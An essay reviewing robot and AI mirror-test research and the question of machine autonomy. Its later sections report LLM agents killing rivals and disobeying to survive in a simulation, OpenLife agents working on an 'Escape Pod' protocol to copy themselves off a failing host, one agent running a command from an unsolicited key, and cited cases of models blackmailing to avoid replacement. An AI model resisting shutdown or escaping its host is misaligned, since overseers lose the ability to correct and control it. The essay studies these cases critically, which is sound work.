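A robot's own movements may not match what it expects to see. If a slow camera delays every image by a tenth of a second, for example, the robot's arm will always seem late. Kahl and Kopp (2018), in *A predictive processing model of perception and action for self-other distinction*, report that people adjust their expectations to a delay only if it is systematic. Their model therefore uses sudden, irregular errors to distinguish self from other.

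A match between prediction and outcome can also mislead. Someone who presses a lift button just as the doors are about to open gets the result she predicted, although she did not cause it. To find out whether the button controls the doors, she would have to press it at other times and see if they respond. Critics of the comparator account have argued for adding this kind of check, called contingency detection. Lanillos, Pages and Cheng (2020), in *Robot self/other distinction*, built a robot that uses both prediction matching and contingency detection.

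### Cancelling one's own effects

The comparison also seems to weaken sensations that people produce themselves, which would explain why it is hard to tickle oneself. Georgie and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarah-Jayne Blakemore and others in which participants moved one robot with the left hand while a second robot turned the movement into a touch on the right hand. The touch felt more ticklish when the experimenters delayed it or changed its path, so the weakening depends on the touch matching the movement in both time and space.

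Roboticists have used the same principle. In one study that Georgie and colleagues review, a humanoid moved its arm at random, learned the usual delay between a command and the movement it saw, and used that delay to identify its own body parts. In another, Lang, Schillaci and Hafner trained a network to predict how a robot's arm movements would change the camera image. The prediction error was larger when a person was also moving in view. The robot could also keep track of objects hidden behind its arm by removing the predicted arm from the image.

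This is useful, since a robot that discounts its own movements can attend to everything else. It also shows that a forward model is enough to produce the weakening. In people, the weakening is at least a sign of something nobody designed. But engineers programmed the subtraction into the robot, so its weaker signal is no evidence that it has a sense of agency.

### The mirror test

A reflection moves exactly when its owner does, but it appears away from its owner's body. In 1970 the psychologist Gordon Gallup gave chimpanzees ten days to get used to a mirror, then put red dye on an eyebrow and an ear of each animal while it was unconscious. When the chimpanzees saw their reflections, they reached for the marks on their own heads. Beulah Amsterdam independently developed a version for infants, in which mothers secretly put a spot of rouge beside their infant's nose. Infants pass this test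 at around 20 months.

*Robot in the mirror* (Hoffmann, Wang and colleagues, 2020) lists orangutans, bottlenose dolphins, Asian elephants and magpies among the other species that researchers have credited with passing the mirror test. In 2019 a team reported that the cleaner wrasse, a small fish, had also passed, which reopened the debate about whether the test measures self-awareness.

Gallup thought that passing the mirror test showed self-awareness, and that an animal needs some idea of how it appears to others to pass. Children start to pass at about the age when they start to show sympathy, which fits his view but could be a coincidence. Robert Mitchell proposed that an animal is likely to pass if it can match the movements it feels with the movements it sees and understands that mirrors reflect what is in front of them. On this account, passing requires no social understanding. The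 primatologist Frans de Waal argues that self-awareness comes in degrees, and objects to using the test to divide species into those that have it and those that lack it.

Training makes the results harder to interpret. Pigeons can learn to use a mirror to find blue dots on their bodies that they cannot otherwise see. Macaques, which normally fail, do better after training with a laser spot that they can feel while seeing it in the mirror. Critics say that a trained animal may have learned to touch marks without recognising itself. Even an untrained animal might take its reflection for another animal with a mark on its face, then check its own face. And an animal that does recognise itself may fail because it doesn't care about the mark.

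### Nico: self, other or neither

In *A Bayesian Robot That Distinguishes "Self" from "Other"*, Gold and Scassellati (2007) wanted to show that Mitchell's kind of matching could work without social understanding. Their robot, Nico, had a head and one arm with the proportions of a one-year-old's. For each moving object in view, its program compared three explanations: the object was Nico, it was another agent, or it was inanimate and appeared to move only because of noise or a fall.

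On the "self" explanation, the object's movement depends on whether Nico's motors are running. The likelihood of everything observed so far is

Πₜ *P*(*Mₜ* | *Φₜ*)

where *Φₜ* records whether the motors were running at time *t* and *Mₜ* whether the object moved. Nico began with no idea how the two were related, since the program set every probability to 0.5. After watching its own arm for four minutes without a mirror, it had learned that the arm appeared to move 73 per cent of the time when the motors were running and 11 per cent of the time when they were not.

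If the motors run in three of six moments, an object that moves in those three and rests in the others has a "self" likelihood of 0.73³ × 0.89³, or about 0.27. An object that moves only in the other three has a "self" likelihood of 0.27³ × 0.11³, or about 0.00003. The likelihoods of two objects can therefore differ by a factor of ten thousand after a fraction of a second of video.

The "other" explanation uses the same probabilities but treats the motor activity as hidden, so the program must infer when the other agent started and stopped. This explanation can fit almost any pattern of starts and stops, so it gives no particular pattern a high probability. The "self" explanation therefore fits better when an object's motion follows Nico's motors.

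Gold and Scassellati then put Nico in front of a mirror. The robot classified its reflection as "self" after one complete arm movement. It also watched Gold for two minutes while he sat, drank water or juggled, and classified him as another agent. Nico got both classifications right in all 20 repetitions, learning afresh for four minutes each time. *Learning About the Self and Others Through Contingency* describes their earlier method, which relied on the delay between an action and the motion it caused, and made more mistakes when a person moved at the same time as the robot.

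The three explanations and the software that separated moving objects from the background were built in. Nico had no representation of its own appearance and did not reach for a mark, so Gold and Scassellati acknowledge that it did not take the complete mirror test. In Yale Alumni Magazine's *I, robot*, Scassellati calls the method "this dumb simple algorithm". If someone had wired a desk fan to switch on whenever Nico's motors ran, the algorithm would probably have classified the fan as "self" too.

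### A robot that learns its reflection

Nico's program used only the timing of movement. Lanillos and colleagues' robot, a TIAGo with a seven-jointed arm, also learned where its hand should appear in the mirror. Its program used active inference, so it reduced prediction errors both by revising its estimate of the arm's posture and by moving the arm.

The robot waved left and right with random pauses, so that another agent could not easily fall into the same rhythm. A network that the team had trained beforehand judged whether the motion in the image was the kind that the robot's current arm movement would cause. At first the robot could not predict where the reflected hand would be. It collected examples that passed the network's check, trained a forward model on them for about ten seconds, and continued waving. Leaving out constants, each new observation then changed its "self" score by

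−*e*²/(2*σ*²) + ln *c*

where *e* is the error in the hand's predicted position, *σ* is the typical size of such errors, and *c* is the probability that the motion depended on the robot's action. An error of one *σ* costs half a point, while an error of five *σ* costs 12.5. A single surprise can therefore outweigh many good matches.

The team tested the robot in ten positions in front of the mirror, with ten runs in each, and it classified the reflection as itself all 100 times. In another 100 runs, it faced a similar robot making the same movements at different times, and it always classified that robot as other. A person who tried to copy its waving did not fool it either. Lanillos and colleagues accept that a perfectly synchronised partner would fool it, but reply that people would also feel some agency over an arm that always moved as they commanded.

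The robot got its perfect score on an easy version of the problem, with one moving object in view and one kind of gesture. It also needed the network that recognised its own effects before it could start learning its reflection. An unplanned result may be more interesting. The robot's estimate of its own arm's position sometimes shifted toward the other agent's hand, and the robot began to make movements that resembled imitation.

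### Reaching for the mark

Neither robot touched a mark. Hoffmann and colleagues focused on this part of the test with the humanoid Nao. A network learned from images of Nao's reflection to predict how the robot's face would look at each angle of the head. A mark then showed up as a difference between the predicted face and the real one.

The eyes and the edges of the face are also hard to predict, so the program had to allow for how much each pixel's error normally varied. If *d* is the difference at a pixel, *μ* the average difference there and *s*² its variance, the program calculated

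(*d* − *μ*)/*s*²

and took the largest region of high values as the mark. Without the division by *s*², many parts of an unmarked face stood out as well.

For the real Nao robot, Hoffmann and colleagues trained the network on 800 images and used sticky notes as marks. In the trials they illustrate, the robot reached for the notes, and so did a second Nao with a very different face, after the network was retrained. They give no overall success rate for either robot.

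The team had moved Nao's arm and head by hand into postures that reached various marks, and a small network learned to connect each mark's position in the image with a posture. Nao could therefore reach for a note without working out where on its face the note was. The program also assumed that the face in the mirror was Nao's own, so a photograph of a Nao with a note on its forehead would presumably have triggered the same reach.

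Nico and TIAGo could therefore recognise a reflection but not touch a mark. Nao could touch a mark, but its recognition of the reflection was assumed. Engineers could probably combine the two abilities in one robot. Hoffmann and colleagues think that how infants and animals reach for the mark is more informative than whether they touch it. For example, an infant who reaches for the wrong side of her face may be using the mirror differently from one who watches her hand in the mirror and guides it to the mark.

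### The wise-men test

In 2015 another group of Naos made the news for a test of reasoning. *Real Robots that Pass Human Tests of Self-Consciousness*, by Bringsjord, Licato and colleagues, adapts a puzzle by the philosopher Luciano Floridi. Three robots each receive a pill that may make them unable to speak, and an experimenter asks which pill they received. In place of pills, the team tapped the robots on the head and secretly muted two of them. All three tried and failed to prove an answer, then attempted to say "I don't know", but only one made a sound. It detected that it had spoken, combined this with the rule that a robot given a dumbing pill cannot speak, and proved that it had received a harmless one.

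The team had supplied that rule and the logic for using it. In a simulated version, they also supplied the fact that the robot had just spoken, so it never had to identify the voice as its own, which is the problem the comparator account addresses. Bringsjord does not believe any of the robots are self-conscious. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *Did three Nao robots pass a test for artificial consciousness?* (2015) calls the news reports of self-consciousness "a gross exaggeration".

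### Current models in front of a mirror

General-purpose models can attempt these tests without being specially programmed for them. *MirrorBench* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 18 models that process both text and images could move a simulated hand to a mark on a body that they could see in a mirror. People succeeded every time. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, succeeded 17 per cent of the time, and random movement succeeded 1.5 per cent of the time. These averages include trials in which the prompt mentioned the mirror and explained how to reason about it.

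*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues, 2026) gave slightly newer models an easier task. Each model controlled a simulated agent that could not see its own body. The model had to use an unlabelled mirror to find out the agent's colour, then move the agent to the cube of the same colour. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the eight models. In the last condition, the model only had to state the agent's colour.

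| | Mirror | No mirror | Mirror and a false statement about its colour | Mirror and other agents | Partly hidden mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91 | 52 | 14 | 67 | 48 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 71 | 14 | 43 | 67 | 14 |
| GPT 5.1 | 52 | 19 | 52 | 38 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 38 | 38 | 71 | 19 |

Without a mirror, nothing in the room showed the agent's colour, yet Claude chose correctly about half the time and named a colour for itself in every trial. Some of its success with the mirror may therefore have come from guesses or accidental clues. Qwen's score was lower but fell much further when the mirror was removed, which is better evidence that it used the reflection. The false statement misled Claude in most trials, even though it always looked in the mirror.

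Developers have since replaced these models, and a newer one handles reflections better in a related task. In *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed mirrors near objects that simulated robots had to handle. When GPT-6 Astra controlled the robot, the success rate fell from 65 per cent without a mirror to 62.5 per cent with one mirror and 47.5 per cent on a mirrored tabletop. The rates for the other four systems fell much more, in one case from about 67 to 4 per cent on the mirrored tabletop. Some robots appeared to reach for reflected objects as if they were real. The experiment did not test whether the robots could recognise themselves.

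A robot can also identify its body without a mirror. In *Sensorimotor Self-Recognition in Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Robots*, Gemini 2.0 Flash received a wheeled robot's sensor readings and had to work out what kind of thing it was. It first answered "static sensing unit" but soon settled on a mobile robot. Another language model gave its answers an average score of 3.27 out of 5. Without the camera, the average fell to 1.66, and Gemini often identified itself as a drone. But anyone reading the same sensor records could have inferred that they came from a wheeled robot, so a correct answer doesn't require Gemini to recognise the robot as itself.

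### Counting coincidences

Nico needed only to count how often two events coincided, and TIAGo needed only to add up prediction errors. If a statistical classifier can do what these robots did, recognising a reflection by its movement is weak evidence of a self. Gold and Scassellati similarly suggest that the mirror test may measure only how well an animal adapts to a new kind of visual feedback.

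One reply is that infants may begin the same way. Newborns respond differently to their own touch than to someone else's, and Hoffmann and colleagues cite evidence that young children use the timing of movement to recognise themselves in images. If a human self develops from sensitivity to correlations like these, a robot's use of statistics doesn't by itself show that it lacks the beginnings of one.

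This is a reasonable defence of the robots as models of an early stage. But infants can detect some of these coincidences more than a year before they touch the rouge, so passing the full test must require something more. Infants also go on to understand that they persist over time and to care how others see them, whereas Nico had learned everything its program allowed within four minutes.

Enactivists would point out that TIAGo's program would classify a perfectly synchronised twin as the robot itself. An animal might make the same mistake about a twin that copied its every movement, but it would starve if only the twin had real food to eat.

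## Does a software agent that must pay for its own running have something at stake?

Unlike the robots in mirror experiments, some software agents now stop running when their money runs out. Such an agent is a program that repeatedly describes the current situation to a language model and carries out the action the model picks. Each call to the model costs money, so an agent on a fixed budget can make only a limited number of calls unless it earns more. Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami, who had earlier worked on the simulated moving cell, first studied how language models behave when a simulated supply of energy runs low.

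### Scarcity on a grid

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put agents on a 30-by-30 grid. An agent used 1 unit of energy per step when it stayed still and 2 when it moved, and each piece of food provided 50. Agents could share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The prompt included these rules, including that an agent without energy would die, but no instruction to survive.

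In one experiment, two neighbouring agents started with 20 units each and no food. An agent that stayed still could last about 20 steps, and killing the other could at most roughly double that. In another, the researchers told an agent to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps. Some agents had a safe path, while others had to cross a poisoned area after the researchers warned them in the prompt that stepping on it would soon kill them. The table gives the percentage of trials in which agents attacked or obeyed.

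| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Obeyed on the safe path | Obeyed despite poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 17 | 100 | 33 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 50 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 100 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 100 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 100 | 83 |

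All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, so there were probably six trials per condition. With so few trials, GPT-4o's drop from five attacks to one could be chance. The evidence for the poison's effect is stronger because the effect appears in several models. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku together obeyed in all 18 trials without poison but in only 6 of the 18 with it.

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that these models absorbed survival instincts from human writing, because so much of it involves reasoning about survival. But the results don't fit a single instinct very well. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed its neighbour in half the trials but always walked into the poison. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually avoided the poison but gave energy away in five of six trials when both agents were starving. Refusing to cross the poison may not be disobedience, since a dead agent can't collect treasure.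 The three models that always obeyed advanced 6.7 squares on average with poison and about 13 or 14 without it, so they may well have died on the way.

The "game" condition added one sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. Masumori and Ikegami take GPT-4o's restraint in this condition as a sign that its usual attacks reflected a real instinct rather than strategic play. GPT-4o could equally have been continuing a story, and behaved differently because a story about a game calls for different behaviour from one about starvation. A bacterium's need for sugar, by contrast, does not depend on how its situation is described.

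The agents also could not use the energy on the grid to pay for anything outside it. Masumori and Ikegami paid for the computing, and when they let agents reproduce freely, the growing population became so expensive to run that they used only GPT-4o-mini for that experiment.

### Six agents with a budget

OpenLife, a project by the same two researchers and others, tied the agents' energy to real costs (Masumori, Doi et al., 2026). The paper covers about twelve weeks of operation, up to mid-June 2026. Six agents had access to messaging, websites, code and payment services, and none had an assigned task. Two used versions of Claude, two Gemini, one GPT and one a locally run model. Every call reduced an agent's budget, and the team counted an empty budget as death.

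A language model retains nothing between sessions. OpenLife therefore stores files in which each agent has described who it is and how it should act, and loads them at the start of each session. The agent can rewrite these files, so each session helps determine how the next one begins. A separate memory holds short statements, linked according to how the language model judges their meanings to be related. After ten weeks, the main part of the first agent's memory had 2,690 items and 10,210 links.

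At first the software woke this agent every five minutes, even overnight. Each waking cost a few cents, and the agent spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going straight back to sleep. After the team lengthened the interval, the agent named itself sami and rewrote its file as a greeting to "the next self who wakes up". The team later let agents set the interval themselves. An agent that detects its falling balance and sleeps longer shows something close to what Di Paolo calls adaptivity. Masumori and colleagues report that agents responded to the budget by saving, waiting and changing strategy.

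The starting balance was $600, and no agent earned enough to keep running before the money ran out. From 9 May the team provided an allowance of $15 a day. Around day 79, sami compiled its essays into a short book and put it on sale. On day 85 a stranger bought a copy for $5, equal to eight hours of the allowance.

Masumori and colleagues blame both the agents and their surroundings. Phone verification and tests to prove that a user is human kept the agents from using many services. But the language models were also much worse at finding work that would support them than at doing work someone gave them. The agents could be gullible, too. One agent, liv, accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking who had sent it. The agents then began to record how much they trusted each contact.

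### Prompts, repairs and an allowance

OpenLife runs on OpenClaw, an open-source platform whose standard prompt describes the agent as a personal assistant with no independent goals and forbids it from pursuing self-preservation. In late April the team removed these instructions and described the agents as "artificial life, living in the real world". They also changed the labels in the agents' transcripts from "Assistant" and "User" to "Self" and "Other".

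Spontaneous messages then grew from a small share of the agents' messages to the majority. The team counted a message as spontaneous if nobody had written in the previous 15 minutes. Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which behaviour emerged and which was prompted by the new description. This limitation matters because, in the scarcity simulation, a single added sentence may have been enough to change what GPT-4o did.

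The agents could also learn about the project's research aims, which the team left out of the prompts but did not hide. Several agents discussed the research and proposed changes to the system. An agent that writes about its own survival may therefore be responding to what it has read about itself. People also created accounts for the agents, repaired failures and added new tools during the run, often because an agent had asked for them.

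Masumori and colleagues defend this help as part of their method, because they could not have discovered what such agents would need without being able to change the system. That is reasonable for a first exploration, but it leaves the effect of the budget unknown. To measure it, they would have needed to run agents with the same prompts, memory and tools but no spending limit. If those agents had also written about survival and tried to sell books, the budget would explain little of the behaviour.

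### What happens when the money runs out

If an OpenLife agent spends its last dollar, its calls to the model stop. The model's weights stay on the provider's servers, where other customers use them, and the agent's files stay on disk. If the same model were still available a year later, someone could pay the bill and restart the agent with its memory intact. The team could also suspend the rule that an agent dies when it runs out of money, and the allowance in effect suspended it.

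The agent does have something particular to lose. Over the first two months, each agent's unprompted text became easier to tell apart from the others', which suggests that their concerns had diverged. But sami differed from another agent on the same model largely because of its files, and files do not decay when nobody reads them. OpenLife prunes and reweights an agent's memory only by running programs, so the memory stays unchanged when those programs stop.

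Masumori and colleagues describe the rewriting of the files as a limited "self-reconstructive loop", and it does resemble self-production. But by Di Paolo and Thompson's procedure, the dependence between the files and the sessions runs only one way. The files enable the sessions, because without them the next session would no longer be sami's in any useful sense, but the files would remain if the sessions stopped. Masumori and colleagues regard their memory and learning methods as partial steps toward operational closure, and claim neither closure nor autopoiesis.

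Income could create a different loop, in which calls produce work, work brings in money and money pays for more calls. Like a robot's loop of driving and recharging, this loop would not be precarious, because outside help can replace the system's own contribution. When the agents' work earned almost nothing, the team's allowance paid for their calls.

Earning a budget is a much harder task for a software agent than recharging a battery is for a robot. An engineer installs the robot's charging dock, whereas the agent has to find customers in a world that nobody arranged for it, and has to discover more of its strategy itself. But a harder task does not give the agent more to lose. The robot's battery and motors at least wear out with use and age, while anyone can copy the agent's files perfectly at almost no cost.

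A budget could matter more if it also paid for storage and the storage company deleted the files of customers who stopped paying. Running out of money would then destroy the agent's memory, unless somebody had kept a copy. The agents themselves worked on an "Escape Pod" protocol, which lets an encrypted copy of an agent move elsewhere once the group agrees that its host computer has died. This would make the agents even less precarious, just as spores make the bacteria in a robot's fuel cell less precarious.

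### Dependence or obedience

An agent can be dangerous without having anything at stake. If it resists being switched off, the people trying to stop it face the same problem whether it has needs or is imitating a character who does. Masumori and colleagues cite Anthropic's report of models that resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced. But they think such behaviour may also show that language models already have a disposition toward self-maintenance, which could develop if researchers gave it a suitable environment.

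Masumori and colleagues propose treating alignment, or making AI act in line with human interests, as compatibility between what agents need to persist and what people need. An OpenLife agent relies on budgets, platforms, human oversight and recognition by other agents, so it would damage its own prospects by harming those who support it. In their 2025 paper, Masumori and Ikegami also argued that rules imposed from above need constant revision as society changes, whereas agents under pressure to survive would adjust by themselves. Masumori and colleagues saw no attempts to seize resources or escape containment during the twelve weeks. They accept that this does not guarantee safety, since people monitored the agents and could halt any of them.

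Dependence gives an agent a reason to cooperate only while the dependence lasts, and an agent that seeks to persist also has a reason to become less dependent. In OpenLife, the dependence is mostly one-sided. The agents need the team's money, but nobody needs sami's essays to stay alive. An agent can also earn money without doing good. One of the agents exposed a fraudulent marketplace for freelance work, which people presumably ran because fraud can pay, and an agent that had to support itself might learn that too.

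In a simulation without language models, selection for persistence produced behaviour that its designer did not intend. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Artificial Id*, had very simple controllers take turns driving one simulated body. Each controller's remaining time ran down 20 times more slowly near food, and a mutated copy of a surviving controller replaced any that ran out. No controller received a reward for approaching food. The body already had rough guidance toward the food, and Shkolnikov expected the controllers to refine it by using their sensors. Instead, selection favoured a nearly constant backward push that kept the body just inside the feeding area without using the sensors.

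The trick did no harm, and the same kind of selection later let the controllers recover when Shkolnikov reversed their left and right food sensors. But selection would preserve a harmful trick just as readily if it helped a controller last. Shkolnikov therefore argues that an agent's authority to act, and the hard limits on what it may do, must stay outside the part that adapts.

Microsoft wants even firmer control, and Microsoft AI describes its goal as AI "within limits" rather than an unbounded entity with high autonomy. On 14 September 2026 the company published a draft code of conduct for its own models. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), a model must never resist correction or shutdown and must treat any violation of the code as a failure. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) adds that models may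 not expand their own goals, and that any agents they delegate work to must also obey shutdown instructions. Microsoft was not yet using the code in training. It planned to revise the code after a public consultation and use it to guide models from 2027, according to Woollacott's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (2026).

OpenLife's team can switch its agents off, so both sides agree that people should keep that power, but they disagree about what the agent itself should be disposed to do. Microsoft would train models to accept shutdown, while OpenLife deleted an instruction against self-preservation and relied on outside controls. Microsoft's position is safer for agents in general use, because outside controls can fail and a model that doesn't resist shutdown gives people a second protection. It also leaves room for useful self-maintenance, since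 an agent could economise on calls to make its budget last and still stop when an authorised person told it to.

Microsoft also states that its AI is "not conscious" and rejects the idea that models might deserve welfare or rights. Enactivists would generally agree that today's models have no needs of their own, and an OpenLife agent loses very little when it is shut down, since someone can start it again. But they could not say either of these things about the machine that Froese and Ziemke hoped for. If its existence depended on its own continuous activity, switching it off would destroy it, and an engineer who trained it to accept shutdown would be training it to act against self-preservation, the one norm that was supposed to be its own.

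## How could anyone tell whether a machine is precariously autonomous?

To start checking whether a machine exists only through its own activity, an engineer could use Di Paolo and Thompson's procedure of stopping one process and seeing which others stop. But nobody can interfere separately with each of the thousands of reactions in a cell, so Beer tried out the definitions on something much simpler. In *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004), he began to analyse a glider, a small moving pattern in a cellular automaton.

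### Taking a glider apart

The automaton is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented and Gardner (1970) described as a solitaire pastime. Each square of a grid is either live or empty. At every step, a live square stays live if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and an empty square becomes live if exactly three are. A glider is a pattern of five live squares that returns to the same shape after four steps, one square further along a diagonal.

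The table shows a glider's first two steps, with columns a, b and c running from left to right. The last column shows what happens if someone prevents square a2 from becoming live at step 1.

| Row | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 2 without the birth at a2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ○ ● ○ | ○ ○ ○ | ○ ○ ○ | ○ ○ ○ |
| 2 | ○ ○ ● | ● ○ ● | ○ ○ ● | ○ ● ● |
| 3 | ● ● ● | ○ ● ● | ● ○ ● | ○ ● ● |
| 4 | ○ ○ ○ | ○ ● ○ | ○ ● ● | ○ ● ● |

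Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul treat each square's update as a process in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*. A process can create a live square, destroy one, keep one live or keep one empty. In the first step, for example, a2 and b4 become live, b1 and a3 die, and c2, b3 and c3 stay live. A process depends on an earlier one if the earlier process produced one of the nine squares that determine its result.

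If the birth at a2 fails, three other processes fail at the next step. Square a3 should become live, but it has only two live neighbours and stays empty. Squares b3 and b2 should each have four live neighbours, so that b3 dies and b2 stays empty. They have three instead, so b3 survives and b2 becomes live. The birth at c4 still happens because it doesn't involve a2. The glider has become a solid rectangle, and one step later it becomes a hollow ring that never changes. If the birth at b4 fails instead, the glider becomes a motionless two-by-two block two steps later.

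The glider's whole network, covering every orientation and different surroundings, has 352 processes and 5,912 links. Thirty-two of the processes enable no others. They produce squares that the glider leaves behind as it moves, so Beer and colleagues count them as waste and exclude them from the closed loop.

Some of these links are weaker than the arrows in Di Paolo and Thompson's procedure. For example, if c1 wrongly became live at step 1, c2 would have three live neighbours instead of two and would still survive. A link shows that one process supplies an input to another, but finding out whether the second process needs that input requires removing the first.

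### What can fall apart

Beer and colleagues derived the limits of what the glider can survive from its network, rather than setting them in advance, by considering every way to fill the surrounding squares to a depth of two. By their count, only about one arrangement in 790 lets the glider survive the next step. In *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis*, Beer found that when gliders appear by chance in a randomly filled grid, their surroundings destroy almost all of them immediately.

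However, the glider is not adaptive. Its limits depend partly on squares two places away, which cannot affect it until a step later, so it cannot respond to them in time. The limits also depend partly on what the observer counts as survival. Beer and colleagues counted any disruption of the network as the glider's end, but they note that the limits would move if a glider that re-formed immediately counted as having survived.

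Beer and Di Paolo (2023) use a glider in the Game of Life to illustrate systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility. They distinguish these kinds by which features of a system are hardwired and which emerge. Only emergent features can disintegrate if they aren't maintained. A glider is systemically fragile because the game's rules don't specify gliders, so it can dissolve into the squares it emerged from. The squares can be live or empty, but they are hardwired, so nothing in the game can remove them from the grid.

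The distinction is useful for machines because applying it requires the engineer to state what she has guaranteed in advance. A robot's habits may emerge and disappear while its motors stay in place, so the robot can be fragile at one level and not at another. Thermodynamic fragility is harder to find in software. Neither the Game of Life nor the simulated cell of 1974 has energy that could run out.

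*The Nature of Organization in Living Systems* (2025) offers a related test for chemical networks that contain reactions that break down their own components. Such a network is "vulnerable" if these reactions can bring it to a state from which it can no longer rebuild itself, and "resilient" if it can always recover. A chemist can use this test to identify a network that could destroy itself, even if it hasn't done so yet.

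Mapping dependencies gives an unwanted result for the two-by-two block, which Gaul analyses as a closed network in *Autopoiesis in RealLife Euclidean Automata*. If someone empties one square of the block, that square even becomes live again at the next step. The method also gave an unwanted result for the settled grid that Di Paolo and Thompson used to argue for precariousness. It requires a complete list of rules and the freedom to disable any process and rerun the system. Gaul estimates that the number of processes grows exponentially as each square responds to a wider neighbourhood, so even small increases in complexity soon make a full map impractical.

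### Structures that channel flows

The philosophers Matteo Mossio and Leonardo Bich use a different kind of closure, called closure of constraints, which starts from the physics of living things. A constraint is a structure that channels a flow of matter or energy without being used up by it. An artery, for example, directs the blood but hardly changes during a heartbeat. Over months, though, cells in its wall die, and the body replaces them using oxygen and nutrients from the blood. The heart pumps the blood and also depends on it. Constraints are closed when each one channels a flow that helps maintain another and itself depends on a flow that another one channels.

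To apply this to a machine, an investigator would list its lasting structures and find out what each one channels, how fast it wears out and what rebuilds it. This would require measuring wear and repair, but not stopping every process. The method correctly excludes the block, which channels nothing. It also excludes a candle flame, which has too few distinct structures to maintain one another.

The test for closure has more trouble with ecosystems. Trees, fungi and pollinating insects channel flows of matter and energy for one another, and many of them would disappear without the others. A forest might therefore count as closed, but few people think it has purposes of its own. The result also depends on how long the investigator watches. Over an hour, both an artery and almost any machine part are stable structures that need no rebuilding.

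### Predicting a system from itself

Both of these methods require knowing what the parts of a system do. Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues wanted a number that could be calculated from a record of behaviour alone. The measure in *Autonomy* (2008) is

*A* = *I*(*S*ₜ₊₁; *S*ₜ | *E*ₜ, *E*ₜ₋₁, …)

where *S*ₜ is the state of the system at time *t* and *E*ₜ is the state of its environment. *A* is the number of bits that the system's present state adds to a prediction of its next state, for someone who already knows the environment's history.

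A lamp that follows a wall switch scores zero, because anyone who knows what the switch has done can predict the lamp. A lamp that flickers at random also scores zero, because its present state doesn't help to predict the next one. A lamp that ignores the switch and alternates between on and off scores 1 bit, the maximum for anything with two states, if nobody knows which state it started in. Its present state is then enough to predict the next one, and the environment's history doesn't help.

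A blinking lamp scores well on a measure of autonomy, though nobody would call it a model of autonomy. It scores well because it retains its last state, which has nothing to do with keeping itself in existence. More generally, a research report by Bertschinger (2009) found a close relationship between measured autonomy and memory.

The measure also works well only if the system cannot influence its environment. If a robot leaves a trail in wet paint that reveals everything about its state, knowing that state adds nothing to knowing the trail, so the robot scores zero even though it made the trail. Ay and colleagues recommend leaving the environment out of the calculation when the system fully controls it. Most organisms influence their surroundings without fully controlling them, so neither version suits them well.

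The data are easier to collect than for the other methods, since an investigator only has to record the system and its environment for long enough. But she has to decide beforehand where the boundary between them lies. Enactivists think an autonomous system draws that boundary itself, so a test that takes it as given leaves part of their question unanswered.

### A checklist for the engineer

The engineer could combine these methods in five questions. The table applies them to a robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger.

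| Question | How to find out | Robot vacuum cleaner |
|---|---|---|
| What does it produce? | List which of its own parts its activity makes | A clean floor and a map of the rooms, but no parts |
| What decays without its activity? | Stop the activity, supply whatever outside help is available, and see what still breaks down | Nothing, if someone keeps the battery charged; its brushes last longer when it stands idle |
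| Do its processes close into a loop? | Block each one and trace which others stop | Driving leads to charging, which allows driving, but a person can carry it to the charger |
| Does it regulate its own drift? | Push it toward different limits and see whether it turns back | It responds to a falling charge, but cannot replace a worn brush |
| Where do its limits come from? | Try to move each limit without rebuilding the system | A software update can change when it turns back; battery chemistry determines when it fails |

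The engineer should not combine the answers into a score. The vacuum cleaner regulates its charge quite well, but this cannot make up for the answer to the second question. Unlike a cell, which renews itself through its own activity, the vacuum cleaner wears out as it cleans.

A recent definition shows why asking about regulation is not enough without the other questions. *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale* (2026) counts a variable as essential if the system's actions affect it, if it affects how responsive the system is, and if it can move the system toward its end. A language model's weights do not qualify, because the model does nothing to avoid or repair damage to them. That is sensible, but the vacuum cleaner's charge seems to qualify if a flat battery counts as the machine's end. The second question addresses whether it should.

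### Does it matter who made it?

The fifth question may seem unfair to machines. Evolution set the limits of organisms, such as normal body temperature in people, yet those limits are still the organisms' own. Being designed therefore cannot by itself prevent a machine from having ends.

Enactivists can accept this, because their definitions concern how a system is organised now. If chemists assembled an exact copy of a pond bacterium molecule by molecule, it would be as precarious and autonomous as the original from the moment it started working. A vacuum cleaner that came together by accident in a scrapyard would still be an ordinary vacuum cleaner, whose parts last whether or not it runs.

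*Life as Plasmas* (2026) makes a similar separation, using a framework that Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo and colleagues proposed in 2004. In that framework, life requires both "basic autonomy", in which an individual maintains itself, and open-ended evolution, which takes a population and a history. A system can have the first without the second. *The autonomy of biological individuals and artificial models* (Moreno, Etxeberria and Umerez, 2008) gives history more weight, explaining autonomy through its origins and evolution as well as its structure. That emphasis is reasonable for explaining how complicated autonomous systems come to exist, but it doesn't imply that a newly made system without ancestors would lack autonomy.

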